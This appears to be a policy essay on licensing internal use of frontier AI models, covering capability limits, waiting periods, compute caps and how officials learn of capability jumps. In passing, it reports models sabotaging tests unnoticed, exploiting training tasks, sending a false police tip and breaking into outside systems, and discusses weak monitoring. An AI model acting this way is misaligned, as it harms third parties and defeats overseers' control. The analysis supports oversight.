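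The exception doesn't help with today's internal models. AI research isn't on the act's high-risk list, and CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment to compare a change against. Lawmakers have also postponed the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028, so no one has practical experience with them yet.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX outgrew its safety assessment

MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) was software that could push down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The original design worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, according to the House Transportation Committee's final report.

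In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised its maximum stabilizer movement to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the previous limit. MCAS could also activate repeatedly and relied on a single sensor.

Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to cover the use of MCAS at lower speeds. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes how Boeing also did not rerun its safety assessments on the new software. Boeing had put an MCAS malfunction in a less severe category partly because it assumed pilots would react within four seconds. If they needed ten, the failure could have counted as catastrophic, which would have required specific safeguards.

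The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*.

*Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (AIN, 2021) reports that government investigators found Boeing had filed no certification documents on its expansion of MCAS. They also found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, while key certification engineers said they did not. Boeing told the House Transportation Committee that it had informed the FAA repeatedly and that FAA staff had seen the expanded MCAS in test flights. Both accounts can be true, because information given to an agency may not reach the person who has to act on it.

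The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, with Boeing's share rising from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. In an internal Boeing survey that month, 39% of the employees who did such work on the FAA's behalf said they had felt "undue pressure". After the first crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no breach of the rules.

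The 0.6 degrees in the 737 MAX's safety assessment was a design figure rather than a pre-authorised licence limit, and nothing automatically stopped the certification when Boeing exceeded it. An AI licence can avoid this by making approval depend on the figure and naming the official who must respond when a developer exceeds it. But an understaffed regulator may still delegate its reviews to the developer, and case-by-case review then becomes self-approval without fixed limits.

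### A specimen licence

The specimen below covers the example model from the previous sections, starting from its day-30 checkpoint. The numbers are invented, and a real authority would need evidence for each.

**1. Permitted changes.** The developer may change the approved version by reinforcement learning, fine-tuning, merging or quantisation. Any other change, including a new pretraining run, needs its own review.

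**2. Limits.** The developer must stop at the level in the third column, which leaves a safety margin below the legal limit.

| What the licence limits | Approved version | Developer stops at | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Reference score | 3 points higher | 5 points higher |
| Successful break-ins on a simulated company network | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Test sabotage that monitors fail to notice | 1% | 2% | 3% |
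| Share of experimental computing power used for experiments designed by AI | 30% | 45% | 50% |
| Copies running at once | 2,000 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Tools | Code editor, test servers, internal documents | Any other tool | Any other tool |

**3. Tests.** Before staff use any version, the developer runs all the capability tests on it with the tools that staff will have. It repeats the tests every 30 days, and measures copies and computing power daily from its logs. Officials test a randomly chosen tenth of the versions themselves.

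If a version reaches a stopping level for capability, staff return to the last version below that level, and the developer may run the new one only for testing. If the share of AI-designed experiments gets too high, the developer starts no more of them; if there are too many copies, it shuts some down. If a model gains access to an unlisted tool, the developer removes the tool and suspends that version until officials have seen the logs. In every case, the developer informs a named official within 24 hours.

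**5. Unlisted dangers.** The developer must also stop if a change could cause a type of harm the safety assessment did not consider, or a failure with a result it did not consider.

**6. Changes to the licence.** Only the authority can change the limits or the tests. The licence expires after 180 days.

The margins differ because some quantities are harder to measure than others. If the measured gain on the capability index has a standard error of one point, a version with a true gain of 5 points would score below 3 in only about 2% of tests. Logs give an almost exact count of copies, so the margin on copies only has to cover the time it takes to shut some down.

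Two of the limits need careful definitions. A copy that works twice as fast should count as two, because otherwise the developer could double the work done without running more copies. An experiment should count as designed by AI even if a person formally approved it.

Officials also have to test the safeguards with every limit reached at once. Monitors that can handle 5,000 copies of the approved version may fail against 5,000 copies of a version that is 5 points better.

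### How many review teams each design needs

Suppose five developers each make 12 requests a year and each review takes one team 30 days. The reviews would take 1,800 team-days a year, so the authority would need about five full-time teams (1,800 ÷ 365 ≈ 4.9). If developers made three times as many requests, it would need about 15.

Five teams is an optimistic estimate because it assumes that they work every day of the year. If a review takes 30 working days and a team has about 230 of those a year, the authority needs eight teams, plus some spare capacity. Even if teams did work every day, standard queueing formulas show that with requests arriving at random times, the average wait would eventually reach about seven months with five teams but only about eight days with six. An authority that hires just enough staff for the average load would probably rush reviews or delegate them, as the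 FAA did.

With pre-authorised limits, the load depends on how often models reach a limit. The table assumes the same five developers and 30-day reviews. It also assumes that time horizons follow METR's trend and that training continues during each review.

| Growth allowed since the last review | Reviews per developer each year | Teams needed | Teams needed if the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
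| 20% | 12.6 | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| 50% | 5.7 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 100% | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

A 20% limit would save no work compared with monthly requests, while a 50% limit would halve the number of teams needed. Random checks would add little work. If each developer made 60 versions a year and officials checked a tenth of them for three days each, the checks would take 90 team-days, or a quarter of one team's year.

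Pre-authorised limits also stop reducing officials' workload if progress speeds up enough. Officials could widen the limits to keep the workload down, but they would then be allowing bigger capability jumps when they had most reason to worry about them.

### A sudden jump in a listed capability

Suppose the developer merges several specialist variants on day 45, and the merged model scores 8 points above the approved version, about the same size as the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

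Both designs should stop this. Under case-by-case review, staff can't use the merged version until officials have tested it. Under the specimen licence, the developer's own tests show that the version is over the limit, so it stays out of use and officials hear about it within a day.

The main difference is that pre-authorised limits rely on the developer's own measurements. A developer that wanted to keep using its new version could test it with poor tools and report a gain of 2 points. Case-by-case review makes this harder, though officials still rely on the developer for access. Under the specimen licence, officials would have a 10% chance of checking that version. If the developer cheated on 12 versions, officials would have about a 72% chance of checking at least one, but they would also have to recognise the cheating.

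### A jump that nobody listed

Now suppose further training teaches the model to divide work among its copies much more efficiently. A thousand copies finish a research project in a third of the time, but a single copy scores no better on any test. The developer hasn't added tools or started more copies, and the share of AI-designed experiments hasn't changed.

The new version would pass every numerical limit in the specimen licence. Clause 5 might catch it, but only if someone at the developer recognised the danger and was willing to stop work. Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, and a developer could just as easily describe better coordination as a routine improvement.

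CERRE gives a medical example of the same problem. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risks of surgery and another to warn staff when patients get worse afterwards. The provider of the first system releases an update, allowed by its change plan, that makes the risk scores more accurate for elderly patients. The warning system sets its alarm levels from those scores, so it may now work less well even though nobody has changed it.

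Case-by-case review has an advantage here because a tester examines the actual version and can follow up anything odd. But a tester who ran the standard tests on a single copy would miss the better coordination too. To find it, the authority would have to give testers hundreds of copies and time to explore.

A licence with limits can provide some of this benefit by measuring results. Every 30 days, the developer could give its whole system the same kind of research project, with new details each time so that the model couldn't learn the answer. A review would follow if the project took less than half as long as it took the approved version. This would detect speedups from better coordination or from faster or cheaper copies, without anyone having to predict the cause.

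Pre-authorised limits could miss a model that had become much better at persuading staff to give it access, but the licence's expiry date would at least limit how long the change went unexamined. If such a jump came at a random moment during a 180-day licence, officials would next examine the model about 90 days later on average. If the developer submitted a new version every 30 days, the average delay would be about 15 days.

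### Which conditions favour each design

Case-by-case review suits large and infrequent changes, especially when nobody knows which new abilities to expect. A new pretraining run is the clearest example. Case-by-case review also suits giving a model a new kind of tool access, such as permission to start training runs, because the effects may be hard to reverse once staff depend on it. It only works if the authority has enough skilled testers to avoid a queue.

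Pre-authorised limits suit frequent, small and reversible changes whose effects the developer can measure well. The authority needs access to raw test results and logs, since it will assess most versions only through records. It must also be able to refuse wider limits at renewal, even if the developer has gone months without an accident.

How fast a model improves matters as much as the kind of change. If a model reaches its limit before officials can complete one review, the limits give the developer little freedom. The example model gains a point every three days during reinforcement learning, so it would reach the 3-point stopping level nine days after approval, and the developer would then wait 30 days for a review. Reviewing one checkpoint a month would be simpler and would require at most about three more reviews a year. Once that training ended and the developer was mostly fine-tuning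 the model or making it cheaper to run, the same limits could allow dozens of changes without a new application.

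## Licensing the use of a new model to build the next one

A model that stays within its capability limits can still design experiments, write training code and produce data for its successor. Requiring permission for internal use would regulate that work directly. No US or EU law requires such permission, but Amodei proposed the main parts of such a rule in November 2026: a risk assessment before training and before internal use, outside testing, and a waiting period during which a developer may not use a new, stronger model to improve later ones.

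### From the training plan to research use

Together, these parts could work like this:

1. Before training, the developer assesses the risks of the planned run. It explains how it will protect the weights, how it will monitor the model, and what it will do if the model turns out stronger than expected.
2. During training, the developer may run the model only to train and test it.
3. Before staff use the model, the developer assesses the exact version they will get, with its tools. Outside testers repeat the most important tests and check the monitoring.
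4. The authority approves that version for stated uses, such as office work or security, or refuses.
5. Once the waiting period has ended, and only if the authority has also approved research use, the developer may use the version to improve later models.

Officials can't tell much about a model's capability before training, as Claude Mythos Preview showed, but they can judge the company's plans at that point. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, gives two examples of events that companies may need to plan for: a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and a model caught trying to get unmonitored access to the company's data centre.

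The fifth step requires approval as well as a wait because a waiting period ends on a fixed day, whether or not anyone has examined the model. Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the wait substantially, but if officials were slow to find a problem, the developer could go ahead.

### What changed between June and November

In June 2026, Anthropic asked for a law that would let the government block or deter dangerous deployments. In an accompanying essay, Anthropic's chief executive used aviation as the template. Either a public agency like the Federal Aviation Administration or government-authorised private organisations would test each model, and the government could block or reverse its release.

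The testers would look at four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Including automated research was sensible, but control over a model's release does little to address that risk. Amodei wrote in June that stricter rules might become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI models came to resemble nuclear weapons material more than aircraft, but he didn't want to adopt such rules before the evidence supported them.

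By September he was asking for the industry to slow down. His first essay on pacing called for embedded evaluators, joint control of the pace of AI by democratic governments and companies, and coordination with China. In the November essay, he turned these proposals into an outline for legislation. Lifland quotes most of the passages relevant to internal use.

| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
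| Risk assessment | Regular reports on the company's models | Each time training or internal use of a new frontier model begins |
| Outside scrutiny | Tests by a qualified third party | Mandatory tests, plus embedded evaluators |
| What the government could block | Deployment | Release, internal deployment and training |
| Use of a new model to improve later ones | No limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |

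Amodei presents the wait as a way to draw a line within a spectrum. At one end, companies have used AI for years to speed up operations on their chips and write code that filters data. At the other end is full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. He thinks that AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should do it. He still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

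The wait would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", which Amodei doesn't define. The law would have to count the total gain since the last version officials approved for research, so that small updates don't add up unnoticed.

### Anthropic's own 14 days

Anthropic has adopted a short version of the wait as an experiment. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work can continue, according to Parekh. Amodei said the company might lengthen the period and that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately working on its successor, The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

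Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the six-week delay to the next model's pretraining, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Meanwhile, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

The postponement delays one training run but lets staff use their best permitted models to prepare for it. The 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of capability research, and would do the same for every later model.

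### How much time a wait buys

Suppose each model generation takes 60 days of research at full speed, and work on the next one starts as soon as the last is trained. If all capability research stopped while the developer waited for a license, a 14-day wait would lengthen each generation to 74 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it to between 120 and 150 days.

Research wouldn't stop, though, because staff could go on using older models. If those kept research going at 70% of full speed, a 75-day wait would still produce 52.5 days' worth of work. The developer would lose only the other 22.5 days:

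time lost = length of wait × (1 − research speed with older models)

The formula holds as long as the wait ends before the next model is ready. The last column of the table assumes that going back one more generation slows research by another 30%.

| Wait | Days per generation if research stops | Days per generation if older models keep it going |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| 14 days | 74 | 64 |
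| 60 days | 120 | 78 |
| 75 days | 135 | 83 |
| 90 days | 150 | 87 |

With a 90-day wait, the successor would be ready after about 87 days, so no model would help build its immediate successor. A longer wait would force researchers to use models two or more generations old.

The 70% figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. It assumes a new model makes research about 1.4 times as fast as the old one did. If each new model doubled the speed of research, work with older models would go at 50% of the new speed, and a 60-day wait would set research back 30 days instead of 18. A wait therefore causes little delay while AI contributes modestly to research, and more as AI takes over. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, since the rule has its largest effect when progress is fastest and most risky. People who doubt that AI research will speed up much also have less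 reason to oppose the rule.

### Häggström's objection

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer inadequate almost beyond words. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, in which case six 14-day waits would gain 84 days. He wants the car to stop, and had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing it from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

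The 84 days are generous to Anthropic, as Häggström says. He assumes that no progress happens during the waits, and he suspects that six generations may be a gross overestimate. If older models kept research going at 70% of full speed, the six waits would gain only about 25 days.

More detailed models give results of the same order of magnitude. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, Lifland estimates delays of about two months for the first and 3.5 to 5 months for the second. Both calculations use the AI Futures Project's model of AI takeoff, so their agreement is weak confirmation.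 Lifland also assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which might not be true of a real law.

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that the proposed waits wouldn't add that much time. The AI Futures Project's August proposal, which comes closer, would let companies use only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine, for AI research. In the invented example, each generation would eventually take about 128 days under a nine-month rule, which would add more than a year over six generations.

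The objection is right about the total delay, but a wait can work for licensing without delaying superintelligence by years, provided officials can decide before the developer has used the new model's gains. Fourteen days is too short even for that, because a full evaluation under the EU's code of practice takes at least 20 business days. A wait of 60 days would leave about a month after the evaluation for a decision. Lifland still sees some value in Anthropic's experiment as practice. It could show, for instance, how often staff need exceptions.

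### When the clock starts

Anthropic's promise covers the days after it finishes training a model. That is clear enough when training has a definite end, but a developer that keeps training a model could use a recent checkpoint for research while saying that the period hasn't started.

In the recurring example, the model gains 20 points between day 30 and day 90. If a 60-day wait began on day 90 and applied only to the finished version, staff could immediately use checkpoints that are almost as strong.

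A rolling rule avoids this. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a deployment lag, which allows research only with models at least a set number of months old, or with models no more capable than those. If the law applied this to every checkpoint, a 60-day lag would mean that the newest checkpoint staff could use on day 90 was the one from day 30, which has none of the 20-point gain. With a 14-day lag, they could use the day-76 checkpoint, about five points behind the newest.

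The rule would need an exception for training the model itself. Reinforcement learning relies on the model's own attempts, so a literal ban could stop the training run. The exception shouldn't cover producing data for a different model, because a developer could then pass on the new model's skills during the wait.

### Rivals and China

Häggström also objects that Amodei supports a legally required 60-to-90-day wait but won't adopt one without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks a company that is on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

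In the example, a company with a 75-day wait would complete about 265 days' worth of full-speed research in a year, 100 days less than a rival with no wait. Parekh reports Amodei's view that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that was alone in waiting could lose its lead within a year. If a less careful rival then took over, the wait would also delay dangerous AI by less than the calculations suggest. This is a good argument for making the wait a legal duty, but a weaker one for limiting it to 14 days, which would set the same company back only about 24 days a year.

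A legal duty would also have to cover rivals' use of the model. If a developer released its new model at once and the law barred only that developer from using it for research for 60 days, competitors could buy access and use the model to improve their own. elifland and romeo distinguish a lag for internal use from a uniform one that also covers outside use. If no frontier developer could use the new model for capability research, competitors wouldn't get a head start, and the public could still use the model for everything else.

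Other executives have been more willing to support slowing down in general than to accept a particular rule. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, backed Amodei's September call within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Backing the call did not commit them to a 60-day wait. Leicht (2026) remarks in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that supporting pacing is much easier than defending one of the many flawed mechanisms for it.

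China raises the same problem on a larger scale, because a US law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that the US led in capabilities by four to eight months. If US companies lost 100 days of research a year and China lost none, the lead would shrink by more than three months a year. But Chinese developers distil American models and use American algorithms, so slower progress in the US should slow them too. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up even if US progress stopped completely.

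Parrack (2026) adds in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main US advantage over China is about nine times as much computing power, which a wait leaves intact. As AI does more of the research, that computing power also provides more of the research labor. The argument would weaken if export controls failed or if China pooled its chips and US companies didn't. A law could allow for this by letting the agency shorten the wait as well as lengthen it.

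### A cap on computing power as an alternative

A wait restricts which model researchers can use but not how many experiments they can run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to capability research. In their example, a company without a limit uses 64% of its computing power for this research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, about three times the delay Gould and Bostock calculate for a 60-day wait.

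A cap works immediately and also slows research done with older models. A wait doesn't slow that research, which is its main weakness. But a cap still lets a developer give a new model control of the remaining research. A wait prevents this while it lasts, so it postpones the day when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals to match its own. elifland and romeo rate caps as about equal to waits or slightly better, and think combining them would be best if politics allowed.

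The wait also gives licensing officials a natural date for a decision. They could make a cap one of the licence's conditions.

### What counts as safety research

During the wait, the developer would want to use its new model to find security flaws, test its behaviour and build better monitors. Banning this would make the wait less useful, but a broad exemption for safety work could allow much of what the wait is meant to prevent.

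The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate capability research from safety research well, because the company knows far more about each project than officials do and most research probably serves both purposes. Dean and Larsen would count work as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering data, training stronger models, and any internal use of AI that supports these. They admit that the definition isn't precise, but think this matters little if a company can't use exempt work to make large capability gains.

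The table applies a rule based on the purpose of the work and one based on its effects to some likely cases.

| Work with the new model during the wait | Rule based on purpose | Rule based on effects |
|---|---|---|
| Finding security flaws in the company's servers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing whether the model sabotages code | Allowed | Allowed |
| Learning why models cheat on training tasks | Allowed | Forbidden if the answer would improve training |
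| Making customers' requests cheaper to run | Unclear | Forbidden if experiments use the same software |
| Writing practice tasks for the next model | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The third row is the hardest case. A model that exploits errors in its training tasks is a safety problem and also learns less from those tasks, so a fix would probably make the next model both safer and more capable. A rule based on the effects of research would delay the fix, while a rule based on its purpose would give the company a reason to describe more of its research as safety work.

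The AI Futures Project suggests requiring publication to address this problem. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research and publish the results and code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. A company that used this share for capability research would be funding work that its competitors could use. The group would start the share at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and later raise it to perhaps 25%.

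Requiring companies to publish also has drawbacks for safety. They may keep their best code and algorithms out of their safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant to their real models. Publishing security flaws before anyone has fixed them would be reckless. A licence could require companies to publish the safety research they do during the wait, except for security work and tests of the model itself.

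A simpler safeguard would be to let safety staff use the new model to study training failures, but bar the company from applying the results to its next model until the wait ended. Someone would still have to check that staff followed this rule. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that verifying a delay in internal deployment requires audited records of how the company uses its computing power.

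If these distinctions proved too complicated or too easy to abuse, the AI Futures Project would drop the exemptions. Safety researchers would then have to work with older models during the wait, which would be a modest loss if those models were only 60 days behind but a serious one if they were nine months behind.

### Two laws on microbes that nobody sells

A law can regulate something dangerous that never reaches a market, as EU law does for some biological research. Directive 2009/41/EC covers the contained use of genetically modified microorganisms, meaning work with barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment. Its duties apply to growing, storing or using the organisms, whether or not anyone plans to sell them.

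A laboratory assesses each use and places it in one of four risk classes. If it can't decide between two, it generally has to take the precautions for the higher one. It also notifies the authority before it first uses its premises for such work. What happens next depends on the class:

- In class 1, the lowest, later uses need no new notification, but the laboratory keeps a record of its assessments.
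- In class 2, it notifies the authority of each use. It can start at once if it has already met the requirements for this class or a higher one there. Otherwise it can start after 45 days unless the authority objects.
- In classes 3 and 4, it needs written consent before it starts. The authority has 45 days to decide if the premises already have clearance for that level of work, and 90 days if they don't.

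An AI law could rank internal uses in the same way. Using a model to help staff draft documents might only need to be recorded, while using it to design and run experiments for its successor would need consent. Most requests would then never reach the officials who handle the riskiest ones. The directive's 90-day limit is similar to Amodei's upper figure, but it caps how long officials can take, whereas Amodei's figures set the minimum time a developer must wait. A licence for research use could set both limits, requiring the developer to wait at least 60 days and the authority to decide within 90.

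The comparison is weaker on containment. A sealed laboratory can keep a microbe away from people while scientists publish what they learn from it. An AI model's most important effects may come from the code and ideas that staff take out and build into the next model. Parekh notes that Anthropic now uses isolated computers for its most sensitive models. These protect against theft and escape but don't slow the transfer of code and ideas to the next model.

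AI licensing would have to cover a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release. The US rules on select agents, a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, went through a similar change. Under a 1996 law, they applied only to laboratories that transferred the agents, so a laboratory that kept its stock did not have to register. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended registration to possession and use. Laboratories now register the agents they hold, what they do with them and where, and the government screens the people who have access.

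A laboratory registered to hold a listed pathogen still needs separate approval for some experiments, such as making the pathogen resistant to a drug in ways that could make the disease harder to control. This is probably the closest precedent for licensing the use of one model to build the next. The laboratory may already study the organism every day, but it needs permission to do the few things that could make the organism much more dangerous.

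The select agent rules also cover people who didn't know they had a listed pathogen. A diagnostic laboratory that finds one in a patient's sample doesn't need to have registered in advance, but it must report the find and normally has seven days to destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered laboratory. A developer whose training run produces a much stronger model than it planned is in a similar position. A licensing rule could give it a few days to report the model and move the weights to secure storage. The developer wouldn't have to delete the weights, but it couldn't use them for research until officials had decided whether to allow it.

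The government can list restricted pathogens by name before anyone applies for a license. A new AI model isn't on any list, and its developer may not know what it can do until it has been tested. An AI version of the pathogen rules would therefore have to define restricted models by their measured capabilities and require the tests before anyone put a model to work.

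## Finding out that a jump has happened

A rule that restricts models by their measured capabilities can work only if officials know which models to measure. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem, the third gap they find in current laws. To show that a law covers a model, an authority needs to know how much computing power went into the model, what it can do and how the developer uses it. But the authority can usually demand those facts only from a developer that the law already covers.

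Kwon and Casper argue that under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a company could spend years ignoring its duty to take part in testing, and the government would find out only if an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

New York's RAISE Act partly solves this with a register. As Kwon and Casper described the act in January 2026, a large developer must file a statement with the state before it develops or operates a frontier model there, and renew it every two years. Officials can use the register to see which companies to ask, but not which models those companies have. California has no such register.

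If company spending determined who must report, officials could identify those companies from accounts and chip purchases without first knowing anything about their models. Every company above the spending limit would then have to list all its models, including internal ones, and officials would work out which needed approval. They would still need to learn quickly when a listed model improved. That information can come from the developer's reports, evaluators inside the company, records of computing use, or employees who speak up.

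### Reports from the developer

California requires quarterly summaries, and New York will require them from January. If a jump happens just after one summary, officials may not read about it for three months. The summaries also leave out test data, methods and incident logs, and Kwon and Casper found nothing in either law that lets officials check a summary against what happens inside the company.

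On their reading, EU officials see even less of a model that is used only inside the developer. The developer must submit its detailed report when it places the model on the market. Until then, officials mainly have the developer's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms.

Incident reports can arrive much sooner. New York will give developers 72 hours to report and California gives them 15 days, and both shorten this to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reporting under the EU code also covers serious incidents involving models that are never released. However, a capability jump isn't an incident, and a much stronger model may be in use for months without causing one.

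A short deadline also does little good if the developer is slow to notice the jump. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, along with other unintended actions by its models during evaluations and internal use. Fortune reported that month that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A gain in research ability could be harder to notice, because it would not leave a trace on an outside website as the tip did.

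Another case took Anthropic about seven months to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfigured test environment had internet access. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. In August, staff compiling transcripts for METR noticed a set the search had missed. It contained the fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

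Anthropic already had the evidence but did not know what it showed, so a law that only required it to report what it knew would not have helped. Preparing material for an outsider helped, which is a reason to require developers to hand over records regularly, even when nobody suspects a problem.

Maheshwari and colleagues propose tying reports to the start of a model's internal use rather than to fixed dates. In each report, the developer would have to argue that the model is safe to use. The same format would work for California, New York and the EU code. To limit the work, the developer could usually focus on its most capable or riskiest internal model. It would send most details about insider threats to regulators in confidence.

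Officials would then hear about a jump at about the time staff started using the model. But developers would only have to report a model that is "substantially more capable" or riskier, and unless the law sets a numerical threshold, each developer would decide whether its own model qualifies.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, divides the useful information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Capabilities and usage matter most for finding jumps. Officials need both because test scores can show that a model has improved, while usage figures can show that a company has given it thousands of experiments to run, even if its scores have barely changed. The paper also weighs the risks of disclosure. A rival could learn a lot from detailed figures, so developers would have to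 give the fullest version to the authority privately.

### What METR's review added to a developer's report

Some developers already publish much more than a quarterly summary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Model 2, an internal-only model that Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The report also warns that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

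In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR staff Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version of that section. They tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If the risk is low because capability is limited, a capability jump could remove the main reason for thinking a model safe, and an authority that missed the jump would be relying on an assessment that no longer held.

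The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These made the reviewers think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An authority with only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring meant to catch a misbehaving model.

The review had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's document and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. The review appeared on 20 October, 97 days after the date the risk report applied to.

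### Evaluators inside the company

Outside tests shortly before release come too late for problems that arise during internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that these tests reveal little about a developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model. The paper argues for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research has taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the point about timing doesn't depend on who does the work.

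Before September, METR had already run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from AI agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the assessment, which ran from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview during that period, but METR published its report on 19 May, six weeks after Anthropic announced the model. Even outsiders who examine the right company at the right time may therefore inform the public too late to be much use to a licensing authority.

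In September 2026, frontier companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Under Amodei's proposal, these evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. Some companies, including OpenAI, have since published principles for outside assessments.

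Anthropic has disclosed the most detail. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to get this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and has held early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have space in Anthropic's offices and use company equipment. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, cautioned that access isn't enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

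Even with this access, outside findings can take months to reach the public. On 5 November, METR published its doubts about whether the 15 July models were still below Anthropic's threshold for automated research. That was 113 days after 15 July, slightly longer than time horizons currently take to double. METR may have had these doubts much earlier, since writing, checking and redacting a public report takes time. A licensing law could require evaluators to alert a named official within days and publish their full report later. The official would also need to see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's public reports.

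Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to refuse the audit. Chan and Huamani report that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it model access and free usage, which it also uses for its own research and engineering.

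The objection about authority is correct. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't order its supervisors to leave. Kwon and Casper give the similar example of nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

Evaluators need less authority to find a jump than to stop one, though. If a developer suddenly withdrew an evaluator's access, officials would at least know that something had changed. Personal ties are also less likely to distort an answer to a factual question, such as which models staff are using, than a judgement about whether a risk is acceptable. A law could give evaluators a right of access, let the licensing authority choose them, and fund their pay through a levy on developers. That would address most of Gyges's complaint, but not the shortage of qualified people.

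Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposes that the developer make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. The paper is about AI models that covertly work against their developers, but the method would suit capability jumps too. For instance, a developer could claim that no model in internal use scores more than 5 points above the last one reviewed, and evaluators could disprove this with one good counterexample.

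### Anthropic's three measures

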